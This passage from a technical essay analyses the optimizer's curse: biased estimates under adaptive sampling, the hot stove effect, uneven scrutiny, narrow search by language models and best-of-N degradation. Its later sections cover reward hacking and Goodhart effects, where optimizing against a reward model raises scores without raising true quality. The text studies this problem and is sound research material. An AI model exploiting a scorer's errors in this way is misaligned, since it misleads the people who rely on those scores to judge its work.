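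The bias in the chosen option's estimate can be negative even if the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose option A returns 60 or 100 with equal probability and option B returns 40 or 50. The agent samples each once. If A leads by more than 30, the agent uses its last sample on A; otherwise it samples B again. It always picks A, which is worth 80 on average. If A's first result was 100, the extra sample lowers its estimate to 90 on average, but if it was 60, the estimate stays at 60. The average estimate of the chosen option is therefore 75, which is 5 too low. This does not contradict Smith and Winkler's theorem, because the theorem assumes unbiased estimates and A's estimate is biased.

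The more usual result is an overestimate. In sequential halving, a common search method, the agent divides its computation equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each round. With eight options and 240 computations, it examines each option 10 times, then the best four 20 times each, then the best two 40 times each. In their 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues prove that under this method every option's estimate is too low on average across all runs, but the winner's estimate is too high. The downward bias arises because better results can take an option into a later round, where it gets more computations. But the winner always gets exactly 70 computations, regardless of its luck, so only the upward bias from picking it for its good results remains.

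lil'UCB is harder to assess because all three decisions depend on earlier results. Its purpose is to find the best option with as few samples as possible. It samples every option once and then works as follows:

1. It adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as the option's samples accumulate, and samples the option with the highest total.
2. It stops when one option has at least 1 + λ times as many samples as all the others together, where the added 1 is a single sample and λ is a positive constant: N ≥ 1 + λ(t − N), with t the total number of samples.
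3. It reports the option with the most samples.

Giving the leading options more computation biases the estimates down, while the stopping rule and the final choice bias them up, so the net effect is not obvious. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's estimate is too high on average, for any number of options and any setting of the method's constants.

Suppose lil'UCB reports option k, and then replace one of k's results with a better one. At every moment, k now has at least as many samples as before, and every other option has at most as many. Option k therefore meets the stopping condition no later than before, and no other option overtakes it. The stopping condition can be rewritten as N ≥ (1 + λt)/(1 + λ), so the number of samples k needs rises with the total t. If the method stops earlier, it reports k after fewer samples of k. The weight 1/N therefore rises or stays the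 same, and the theorem gives an upward bias. Examining the leader more often increases the overestimate here because it makes the method stop sooner.

Shin and colleagues checked this in simulations with three options worth g, 0 and −g and a noise standard deviation of 1. On average, lil'UCB overestimated the option it reported for g = 1, 3 and 5, and the overestimate grew with the gap. lil'UCB stops sooner when the choice is easy, so it has fewer samples and a noisier estimate. In Smith and Winkler's example, by contrast, the amount of evidence was fixed, and disappointment shrank as the gap grew. The 2020 paper also proves that lil'UCB on average underestimates any given option in the runs where it reports a different one, even if the unreported option is the best.

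### Two options and a third trial

In a small example, options A and B each succeed with probability 0.5. The agent tries each once and picks the one with the higher success rate. At least one option succeeds in three of the four equally likely outcomes, so the chosen option's estimated success rate averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too high.

The agent now gets a third trial. It might always run this trial on A, run it on the current leader (A if the two are tied), or run it on A only when both options have failed. The table gives the winner's average estimate after each pair of first results.

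| First results | No third trial | Third trial always on A | Third trial on the leader | Third trial only after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A succeeds | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Only B succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both fail | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.8125 |
| Winner's overestimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |

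Always using the third trial on A does not reduce the overestimate. The extra trial lowers the winner's estimate when only A has succeeded and raises it by the same amount when both have failed. In the other two cases B has succeeded, so the agent can pick B regardless of the third trial's result.

Using the trial on the leader reduces the overestimate, because it also checks B when B is ahead. This is the greedy rule, which Nie and colleagues analyse for the same set-up. With a third trial there are eight equally likely cases:

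| A's first trial | B's first trial | Third trial | A's rate | B's rate | Winner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success | Success | A fails | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | A succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | A fails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Success | B succeeds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | Success | B fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Failure | A succeeds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
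| Failure | Failure | A fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates of A and of B each add up to 3.5, an average of 0.4375, so the agent underestimates each option by 0.0625 on average. The winner's rates add up to 5.5, an average of 0.6875, so the agent overestimates the winner by 0.1875 on average. The average for each option is still too low because the agent underestimates the rejected option by an average of 0.3125, compared with 0.25 when there is no third trial.

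Nie and colleagues also give the biases for options with unequal chances of success, p for A and q for B:

bias of A = −½p(1 − p)q,  bias of B = −½q(1 − q)(1 − p).

The formula for B is easy to check. The agent tries B again only if A fails and B succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)q, and the second trial then lowers B's rate from 1 to an average of (1 + q)/2, a drop of (1 − q)/2. The better option does not always have the smaller bias. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, A's estimate is too low by 0.036 and B's by only 0.008, because the agent rarely tries B a second time. (The paper's own comment on the formulas reverses this comparison.)

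An agent that uses the third trial only after two failures stops when satisfied, because one success is enough to end its deliberation. It runs 2.25 trials on average, more than an agent with no third trial, but its overestimate is larger, at 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The overestimate grows because the extra trial never retests a success and only gives the agent another chance to get one after two failures.

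Under the reverse policy, the agent stops if the options are tied and otherwise runs a third trial on the leader. The winner's estimates in the four rows are then 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which average 0.625. The overestimate falls to 0.125, half of what it was without a third trial, and the agent runs 2.5 trials on average.

Further computation on the leading option can reduce the optimizer's curse, but stopping once the estimate looks good enough increases it. New results for the leading option equal its true value on average. If its estimate is too high by e after n results, m more results therefore reduce the expected excess to e·n/(n + m), provided the agent collects all m regardless of what they show and keeps the same option. The reduction is smaller when the agent can switch. For example, if options A and B each succeed once and A then fails, the agent switches to B, whose estimate still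 rests on one unchecked success.

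## Beliefs about options left unexamined

An agent that favours promising options corrects more of its overestimates than of its underestimates, which produces the downward bias that Nie and colleagues proved. The uncorrected underestimates also affect what the agent later believes about the options it has dropped and whether it ever returns to them.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. They wanted to explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and slow to change. They argued that this behaviour can arise from repeating whatever has worked, because an agent that does this avoids options that at first look worse than they are. The usual explanation is instead a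 trait, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

A small model shows how strong the effect can be. An agent has a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky option whose results follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It doesn't mind risk. It keeps trying the risky option as long as the average result is at least 0, and otherwise returns to the safe option for good. By a classical result on random walks, the probability that the average has never fallen below 0 in n tries is

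C(2n, n)/4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is 0.50 after one try, 0.18 after ten and 0.06 after a hundred. By then, 94% of such agents have concluded that the risky option is worse than the safe one, although the two are equally good, and none of the 94% will ever test that conclusion again.

The mistake does no harm here because the options are equal. If the risky option instead has a mean of 0.5, 31% of agents still drop it after one try, and about 47% drop it eventually. Those agents then miss out on an average of 0.5 per period. With the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.25, 2% drop it after one try. The agent therefore avoids options with variable results more often than equally good options with steady results, which looks like risk aversion to an observer. Agents can also wrongly drop new options, because a single bad result can dominate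 a short record.

An agent can protect itself by trying an option more times before judging it. If it always tries the option with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 ten times first, the average has only a 6% chance of being below 0. But it then has to try every bad option ten times as well.

The effect also occurs when an agent takes smaller samples of options it thinks inferior instead of abandoning them completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to this case. For example, an agent might try an option with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 once, then nine more times if the result was positive but only once more if it was negative. A positive first result averages 0.80, and including the nine later results brings the average estimate down to 0.08. A negative first result averages −0.80, and including the single later result brings the average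 estimate up only to −0.40. The final estimate is therefore too low by 0.16 on average.

### Agents that sample rationally

The agents in these examples take their averages at face value. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic patterns of error can arise even if an agent knows how its sample came about and processes its information perfectly. The agent's search must be "interested", meaning that the agent cares about the outcomes it gets while it is learning, as a diner does who has to eat every meal they sample.

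We can see how this works with options whose success rates μ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent can always fall back on a familiar option that succeeds half the time. It knows the spread of rates, so after k successes in r tries it correctly calculates a posterior mean of (k + 1)/(r + 2). It keeps trying an option while this is at least 0.5, which is the best policy for an agent that cares only about its next result. It therefore drops the option once failures outnumber successes. This is certain to happen eventually if μ is below 0.5, and happens with probability (1 − μ)/μ if μ is higher. The share of options the agent drops is

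1/2 + ∫ (1 − μ)/μ dμ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

with the integral running from 0.5 to 1.

The agent ends up judging 69% of the options worse than the familiar one, though only 50% are. It drops 39% of the good options and, in the long run, all of the bad ones, so its only lasting mistakes are the good options it dropped. Its estimates are still right on average, because correct updating doesn't push them up or down on average. Among the dropped options, the posterior means and the true success rates both average 0.36. An agent that cared more about the future would persist longer and drop fewer good options, but it would still drop some.

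The pattern changes if the agent keeps receiving results for an option it avoids. For example, friends may keep describing a popular restaurant to someone who had a bad meal there. If such reports continue indefinitely, the agent learns the restaurant's true quality. It will judge half of all such options better than the familiar one, compared with 31% of the options it must try for itself. Le Mens and Denrell use this mechanism to explain why people may prefer popular alternatives or members of their own group. Their proof shows that a rational agent could have these preferences, but not that the people who have them sampled rationally.

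### Knowing what one has skipped

Two agents have each tried an option once and seen it fail. The first values the option at 1/3, the posterior mean, and knows there is a 25% chance that the option succeeds more than half the time. The second takes the observed success rate of 0 as settled. Both return to the familiar option, so an observer can't yet tell them apart.

If the success rate of the familiar option falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the first agent goes back to the option it dropped, because it knows that it is ignorant about that option. The second agent does not go back, because it has mistaken its ignorance for a low value.

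An agent that stores only observed success rates can lose track of how much evidence it has about each option. It records 0 both for an option that failed on its only try and for one that failed on all of a hundred tries, although under a uniform prior their posterior means are about 0.33 and 0.01. Storing the number of tries along with the rate preserves the difference.

Sometimes the results are missing, and the agent has to infer what they were. In *What you see*, Enke describes this as drawing inferences from signals one did not observe. Suppose an agent reads in its predecessor's notes that the predecessor tried an option once and then gave it up. If the agent knows that the predecessor gave up only after disappointing results, it can infer that the one try failed. It can also see that a single try was little evidence for giving up.

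### Uneven scrutiny

The hot stove effect occurs because the agent stops examining an option after a disappointing result. If the agent instead checks the disappointing result again, this leads to the opposite error.

Suppose a firm correctly expects a project to earn $10 million, and its first calculation is equally likely to come out $4 million too high or $4 million too low. If the figure is high, the firm accepts it. If the figure is low, the firm searches the spreadsheet for a mistake and manages to correct it three times in four. The firm's final estimate is too high by

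0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 = 1.5

million dollars on average. Every correction the firm makes is genuine, and the bias comes from the favourable errors it never looked for.

The firm may recheck low figures merely because they surprise it, even if it doesn't want the project to succeed. A firm that expected a loss would recheck the high figures instead and end up too pessimistic. Such uneven checking tends to preserve what the agent already believed.

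In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) examines whether beliefs formed in this way can be reasonable. He starts from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. People who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder saw mixed evidence on the question and moved further apart. They had examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and the flaws they found were largely real.

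Kelly contrasts this with dogmatism, in which a person dismisses evidence just because it conflicts with what they believe. A dogmatist who hears two equally reliable experts disagree will side with whichever one spoke first, which is unreasonable. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument because he thinks its conclusion is false. In the other, his doubt makes him study the argument unusually closely, and he finds an equivocation in it. Kelly considers the second Cebes fully justified, because the equivocation would give someone who believed the conclusion just as good a reason to reject the argument.

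People also look harder for alternative explanations of unwelcome facts. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, someone who believes in deterrence may accept deterrence as the explanation at once, while a sceptic looks for another. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, the fact supports deterrence less strongly for them than for the believer. In Kelly's view, how confident a person should be in a hypothesis depends on which rivals they are aware of. How long to go on looking for rivals is a practical question, and the answer may depend on how much time the person has.

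Taber and Lodge (2006) describe a stricter standard, common in normative models of decision-making, which requires people to collect evidence independently of their prior judgment. Uneven scrutiny violates this standard from the start. But an agent with limited computation has a good reason to check surprising results first, since a result that contradicts a well-supported expectation is more likely to contain a mistake. Deciding what to believe afterwards is harder. As Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization*, Kelly's defence of the resulting beliefs applies only to people who don't realize that their scrutiny was uneven. Those who do realize it should expect to find flaws mainly where they looked. If they look hard at an unwelcome result and find no flaws, they should take it more seriously than before.

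Dorst argues that people can knowingly scrutinize unevenly and still be rational, even though they can predict which way their beliefs will move. To allow this, he gives up the standard assumption that a rational agent can always tell what its evidence supports. He compares looking for a flaw with looking for a word that fits a pattern such as P?A?ET. Someone who thinks of "planet" knows what to conclude, but someone who thinks of nothing doesn't know whether there is no such word or they have missed an obvious one.

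In Dorst's model, a fair coin flip determines whether the pattern has a solution, and if it does, the person finds it half the time. The table compares how confident a standard Bayesian and Dorst's rational agent should be that a solution exists.

| Case | Probability | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and the person finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and the person misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
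| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average confidence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Dorst's agent and the standard one differ only when the person misses the word. Dorst thinks the pattern then looks faintly like a word, and that a rational person responds to this hint without being sure the hint is there. His agent is never less accurate than the standard one, but it can expect its confidence to rise. Someone who searches only unwelcome studies for flaws can likewise expect to become more confident that those studies are flawed.

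Dorst tested the prediction in an experiment. One group saw a solvable pattern if a coin had landed heads, and the other saw one if it had landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 57.7% confident of heads and the second 36.3%. The gap was smaller when participants saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but easier to interpret. The experiment supports his claim that such searches make people's opinions diverge, but it can't show that their changes in confidence were rational.

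The main objection concerns a person who misses the word and is left 2/3 confident that there is one. In the model, this confidence arises only when there is a word, so a person who knew the model, noticed their confidence and trusted themselves to have responded correctly could infer that a word exists. Dorst's agent must therefore doubt its own rationality. Dorst accepts this and argues that such doubt is often reasonable.

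Dorst's case is weaker over a long series of searches. He concedes that if every update must be expected to improve every possible decision, rational people cannot confidently predict that they will polarize. He avoids this result by requiring expected improvement only on the questions the agent should care about, and by allowing the agent to forget the details of each search. He also concedes that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate with even-handed scrutiny. An agent that can choose its policy in advance therefore has reason to check welcome and unwelcome results alike, even if Dorst is right about each search.

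### How widely language models search

The narrower an agent's search, the more options it leaves unexamined. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied language models as optimizers of low-level computer code. They first tested how the models search for the lowest value of an unknown function. At each of 50 steps, the model saw the points it had already proposed, with their scores, and proposed a new one.

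The researchers compared three models with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that draws proposals from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts it as scores come in. They also tested Centaur, a hybrid in which the language model can override CMA-ES, and a tree search that makes the model branch out. The table gives the average percentage of the search space each method covered.

| Problems | Language model alone | CMA-ES | Centaur | Tree search |
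|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial functions | 35.3 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 96.4 |
| Physical systems | 21.6 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 96.3 |
| Standard benchmark, two dimensions | 26.2 | 37.1 | 34.6 | 83.4 |
| Standard benchmark, five dimensions | 19.6 | 41.1 | 49.8 | 78.8 |

On average, the language models covered the least in all four sets, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 70.9% on the artificial functions, more than CMA-ES. The coverage measure is crude because it takes the volume of a ball centred on the average proposal and reaching to the farthest one, so a single distant proposal can make a narrow search look broad.

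In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points and their scores and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when they prompted the model to proceed like Bayesian optimization, a method that can also favour little-explored regions.

Staying close to the best point wasn't always a disadvantage. On the artificial functions, which have many low points, the language models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 of 100 problems. They won only 40 of 100 on the physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, and 13 of 48 on the five-dimensional benchmark. The study recorded where the models searched but not what they believed about the regions they skipped, so it doesn't show whether they considered those regions bad or unknown.

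The researchers found a similar pattern when they fixed the code of 18 graphics-processor tasks and let gpt-oss-120b tune only the settings. In the nine tasks that computed the softmax function, 84% of the model's proposals for the number of threads fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% for the classical optimizer Optuna-TPE. With the same 50 trials per task, Optuna-TPE found faster settings than the model in 14 of the 18 tasks.

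## When overestimation leads to a worse choice

An agent that overestimates the option it picks may still have picked the right one. Suppose the true values of all its options come from one normal distribution with mean m, and the errors in its estimates are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The posterior mean of each option is then m + b(V − m), where V is the option's estimate and b is the same for every option, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value. If m is 5 and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 2, b is 0.5, and estimates of 10 and 8 correspond to expected values of 7.5 and 6.5. An agent that picks the first option and expects 10 will be disappointed by 2.5 on average, but it could not have made a better choice with the same evidence. If it had shrunk its estimates first, it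 would have picked the same option and expected less from it.

The agent makes a worse choice if the two rankings differ, or if its decision depends on the size of the highest estimate as well as on which option has it.

### Options with unequal errors

The prior mean is still 5 and the prior standard deviation is still 2. The agent estimates option A at 10 with an error standard deviation of 4, and option B at 8 with an error standard deviation of 1. For A, b is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the expected value is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0. For B, b is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the expected value is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. An agent that chooses the option with the higher estimate picks A, which is worth 1.4 less than B on average.

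The average loss over many such choices is smaller, because the two rankings usually agree. If the agent always chooses between one option measured as poorly as A and one measured as well as B, it gets 5.64 on average by picking the higher estimate, 5.80 by picking the higher posterior mean, and 5 by picking at random. By ignoring the difference in noise, the agent therefore loses a fifth of the gain over random choice that its estimates make possible.

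Selective deliberation creates unequal errors because it gives some options more computation than others. In the earlier simulation example with a uniform prior, an option that succeeded in three out of three simulations has a success rate of 1 and a posterior mean of 0.80. An option that succeeded in 18 out of 20 has a success rate of 0.90 and a posterior mean of 0.86. An agent that compares success rates picks the first option, even though the second has the higher posterior mean.

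An option with a higher estimate can also have a lower expected value when the errors are equal but the options come from groups with different means. With b = 0.5, an option estimated at 10 from a group with a mean of 5 has an expected value of 7.5, while an option estimated at 9 from a group with a mean of 8 has an expected value of 8.5.

### Sure alternatives and budgets

If both errors instead have a standard deviation of 2, A's expected value is 7.5 and B's is 6.5, so the agent is right to rank A above B. But if it can also have a sure 7.8, it should take that, and an agent that believes its estimate of 10 for A will choose A instead. A would be the better choice only if the estimate for A were above 10.6, because 5 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 7.8.

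A sure alternative has no estimation error, so comparing it with an estimated option is an extreme case of unequal errors. A firm that ranks its projects correctly can still overestimate the best one and fund it when keeping the money would be better. Likewise, an agent may stop deliberating too early if it overestimates its leading option when comparing it with what further deliberation might yield.

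Even when overestimation doesn't change which option the agent picks, it can cause harm if the agent commits more to options with higher estimates. Suppose an agent that invests x in an option gets μx back and bears a cost of x²/2. The best investment equals the expected value of μ. For option A, the expected value is 7.5 and the estimate is 10, so an agent that trusts the estimate invests 10 and makes an expected profit of 25, when investing 7.5 would yield 28.1. If the estimate were more than twice the expected value, the agent would lose money on average, even though a smaller investment would have been profitable. A bid in an auction is a commitment of this kind. In Q-learning, a method by which programs learn from trial and error, the highest estimate is also used to compute the estimates for earlier actions, so one overestimate can distort other choices.

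### Beam search

A longer list of options produces a larger overestimate, which suggests that a wide enough search could lead to worse choices. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about beam search, a method for improving the answers of language models. The model writes its answer in steps of about a paragraph. At each step, it writes k continuations of each of k partial answers. A scorer rates these k² candidates, and the search keeps the k with the highest scores. With k = 1, the model writes one answer from start to finish.

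Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers, perplexity and a process reward model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model's own probabilities, and lower scores count as better. The process reward model is a separate model trained to estimate the probability that a step is correct. The researchers tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

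| Language model | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | Trained step scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Trained step scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Trained step scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

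With the trained scorer, the models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. With perplexity, Qwen gained almost nothing, Mistral lost 3.9 points and Llama lost 5.4. The losses are uncertain. The standard error at k = 4 is 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so both losses are smaller than two standard errors of the difference, if the errors at the two widths are independent. The difference between the scorers at k = 4 is clearer, at 11.1 points for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral.

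The explanation that Dalal and colleagues offer starts from a simple model. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, the other n − 1 are wrong, and the correct one is better by Δ. The highest of the wrong candidates' scores exceeds their average by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which is the usual growth of the largest of many normal errors. The correct candidate has only one score, so it gets no such bonus. The bonus equals the quality gap Δ when the number of candidates is

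n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

and with more candidates than this, Dalal and colleagues expect search to make answers worse. A scorer with Δ = 2.33σ could handle 16 candidates, which corresponds to k = 4. They did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer, so the experiment tests only the broad claim that a better scorer supports a wider search.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, however large it is. With n = 1, the only candidate is correct, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall as the pool grows, even with an excellent scorer. A real language model that gets a question right 40% of the time will produce about 40 correct answers in 100 attempts. Dalal and colleagues call this assumption the hardest case, which would make n̂ a lower bound on how many candidates can be searched safely. But a lower bound cannot support their conclusion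 that searching beyond n̂ degrades performance.

### Why equal errors do no harm

If every candidate is correct with the same probability p, and the errors are independent and equally distributed, picking the top score is on average at least as good as drawing one candidate at random. To prove this, we compare two candidates, i and j, in a fixed pool where i is better. Whenever j comes first, swapping their errors puts i first, because i then has the error that made j win, added to a higher true value. The swapped errors are as likely as the original ones, so i wins at least as often as j.

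Better candidates therefore win at least as often as worse ones, and the winner's true value is on average at least as high as the pool's average. On average, a proportion p of the candidates in a pool of any size are correct, and a single random draw is correct with probability p.

The argument extends to beam search. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the model would reach the correct answer if it finished writing without further selection. Writing one more step leaves this probability unchanged on average. Keeping the candidates with the highest scores cannot lower it on average, provided that the errors at each step are new, independent and equally large. Under the noise that Dalal and colleagues assume, a wide beam therefore cannot do worse than a single answer, and any real loss of accuracy in Llama and Mistral had another cause.

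### When wrong answers get the highest scores

One possibility is that the scores of wrong answers vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a simpler search called best-of-N, in which a language model writes N complete answers and a scorer picks one. Each answer is correct with a fixed probability. Scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w for wrong ones.

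In a large pool, the highest correct score is roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N) and the highest wrong score is roughly μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N). If the two standard deviations are equal, the bonuses cancel, the higher mean decides, and accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with N and then falls toward zero. The highest wrong score catches up at about

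N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

This resembles the formula for n̂, but with the difference between the two standard deviations in place of the noise. When that difference is zero, the wrong answers never catch up.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability that the top-scoring answer is correct:

P_N = N · p · E[H(Y)^(N−1)],

where Y is the score of a correct answer and H(y) is the probability that an answer of either kind scores y or less. The table below uses it for p = 0.5, with a mean score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. The last column shows what happens under the assumption of a single correct candidate.

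| Number of answers | Half correct on average, equal spread | Half correct on average, wrong answers' spread 1.5 | Exactly one correct, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 63% | 34% |
| 100 | 93% | 45% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 21% | 2% |

The scorer is the same in the first and last columns, so the fall in the last column comes from the shrinking share of correct candidates. Even there, the scorer's top choice from a pool of ten is correct 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. In the first column, the overestimate of the top answer grows with N while the choices keep getting better. Selection eventually does worse than a single random answer only in the middle column.

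Wrong answers may well have more variable scores, since some are obviously wrong and others are convincing. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, although the average judge accepted only about half. Adding more judges does little to reject a wrong answer that most of them accept.

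As N grows, accuracy approaches the proportion of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct, which can differ greatly between subjects. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest score from one combined scoring system gave 86–93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge. These results show that a scorer can be excellent on one subject and poor on another, though they don't establish that picking the top score was worse than picking an answer at random.

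Perplexity could fail in a similar way, because the model may assign a higher probability to a fluent wrong answer than to a correct but unusual one. In a case study, Dalal and colleagues examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly with k = 1 and incorrectly with k = 4, and found that the wider search had always ended with the higher-scoring answer. This doesn't settle whether perplexity misled the search, because a search that selects for score will usually end with the higher-scoring answer when it is right, too. They also found that the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. Such near-ties could explain why search didn't help, but choosing between them at random would not make the answers worse than a single attempt.

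*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper links the declines to the winner's curse, but a decline also requires quality to fall as the score rises over some part of the score's range. The paper's theorem states that, for any bounded measure of quality, average quality changes direction at most once as N grows. This needs a further condition, because the average can change direction twice if quality rises, falls and rises again with the score.

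Changing the selection rule can help when high scores are less reliable than moderate ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical answers, since the scorer is less certain about them. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-N selection improved and then got worse as N grew, while selection with the penalty kept improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high as N grew. It instead chose among 75 candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

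Dalal and colleagues suggest another correction, subtracting the expected overestimate from the highest score, but have not tested it. If the errors are independent and equally large, this correction cannot improve the choice. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the ranking, and subtracting it only from the highest may put the candidate with the second-highest score first without any evidence in its favour.

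### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors unrelated to quality can make a wide search worse than a narrow one if a few of them are enormous. This can happen when the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a common example of heavy tails, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

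Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider only options whose estimates exceed a threshold t, and ask what happens to their average true value as t rises without limit. The errors are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues proved two results:

- If the errors are heavy-tailed, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, E[μ | V ≥ t] returns to E[μ], the average of all the options.
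- If the errors have a very light tail, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, E[μ | V ≥ t] grows without limit.

An extremely high estimate usually combines a high true value with a favourable error when the errors are light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the estimate usually comes from one huge error and so gives almost no information about the true value.

Rare but large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose true values are normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the agent's estimates are exact, except that a software bug adds a random amount between zero and a million to one estimate in a thousand. With ten options, the agent's choice is worth 65 on average, and with a hundred it is worth 73. With a thousand options, the bug probably affects at least one estimate, and the average falls to 62. With ten thousand, the agent almost always picks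 the option that the bug has inflated most, regardless of its true value, and the average is 50. Searching ten thousand options is then no better than picking one at random. It is also no worse, because the swapping argument holds for errors of any distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* is mainly about training language models to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty and no gain in true value.

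Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one set, from random text, was ambiguous. The scores contain true quality as well as error, and a sample of this size provides little information about extremes rarer than one in tens of thousands. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had nevertheless found that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality.

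Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selection fails even though the estimates are unbiased for every true value and the errors have light tails. True values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Extremely high estimates then come almost entirely from the middling options, so extreme selection never finds the best ones. As selection becomes more extreme, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because among the options with errors, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high estimate. Their conclusion still holds, since an agent that knew the true values could do much better than 1.

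El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example of the strong kind. True values have an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. In the simplest version, each error is 1 plus a random amount whose average is 1 divided by the option's true value. Options with estimates above 100 then have an average true value of only about 0.01, so an agent that selects for high estimates ends up with nearly the worst options available. Every error in this example is positive, so the estimates are heavily biased upward.

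When true values and errors are jointly normal, the analysis by Majka and El-Mhamdi leads to a simple condition for harm of this kind. With c for the covariance between error and true value, the posterior mean becomes

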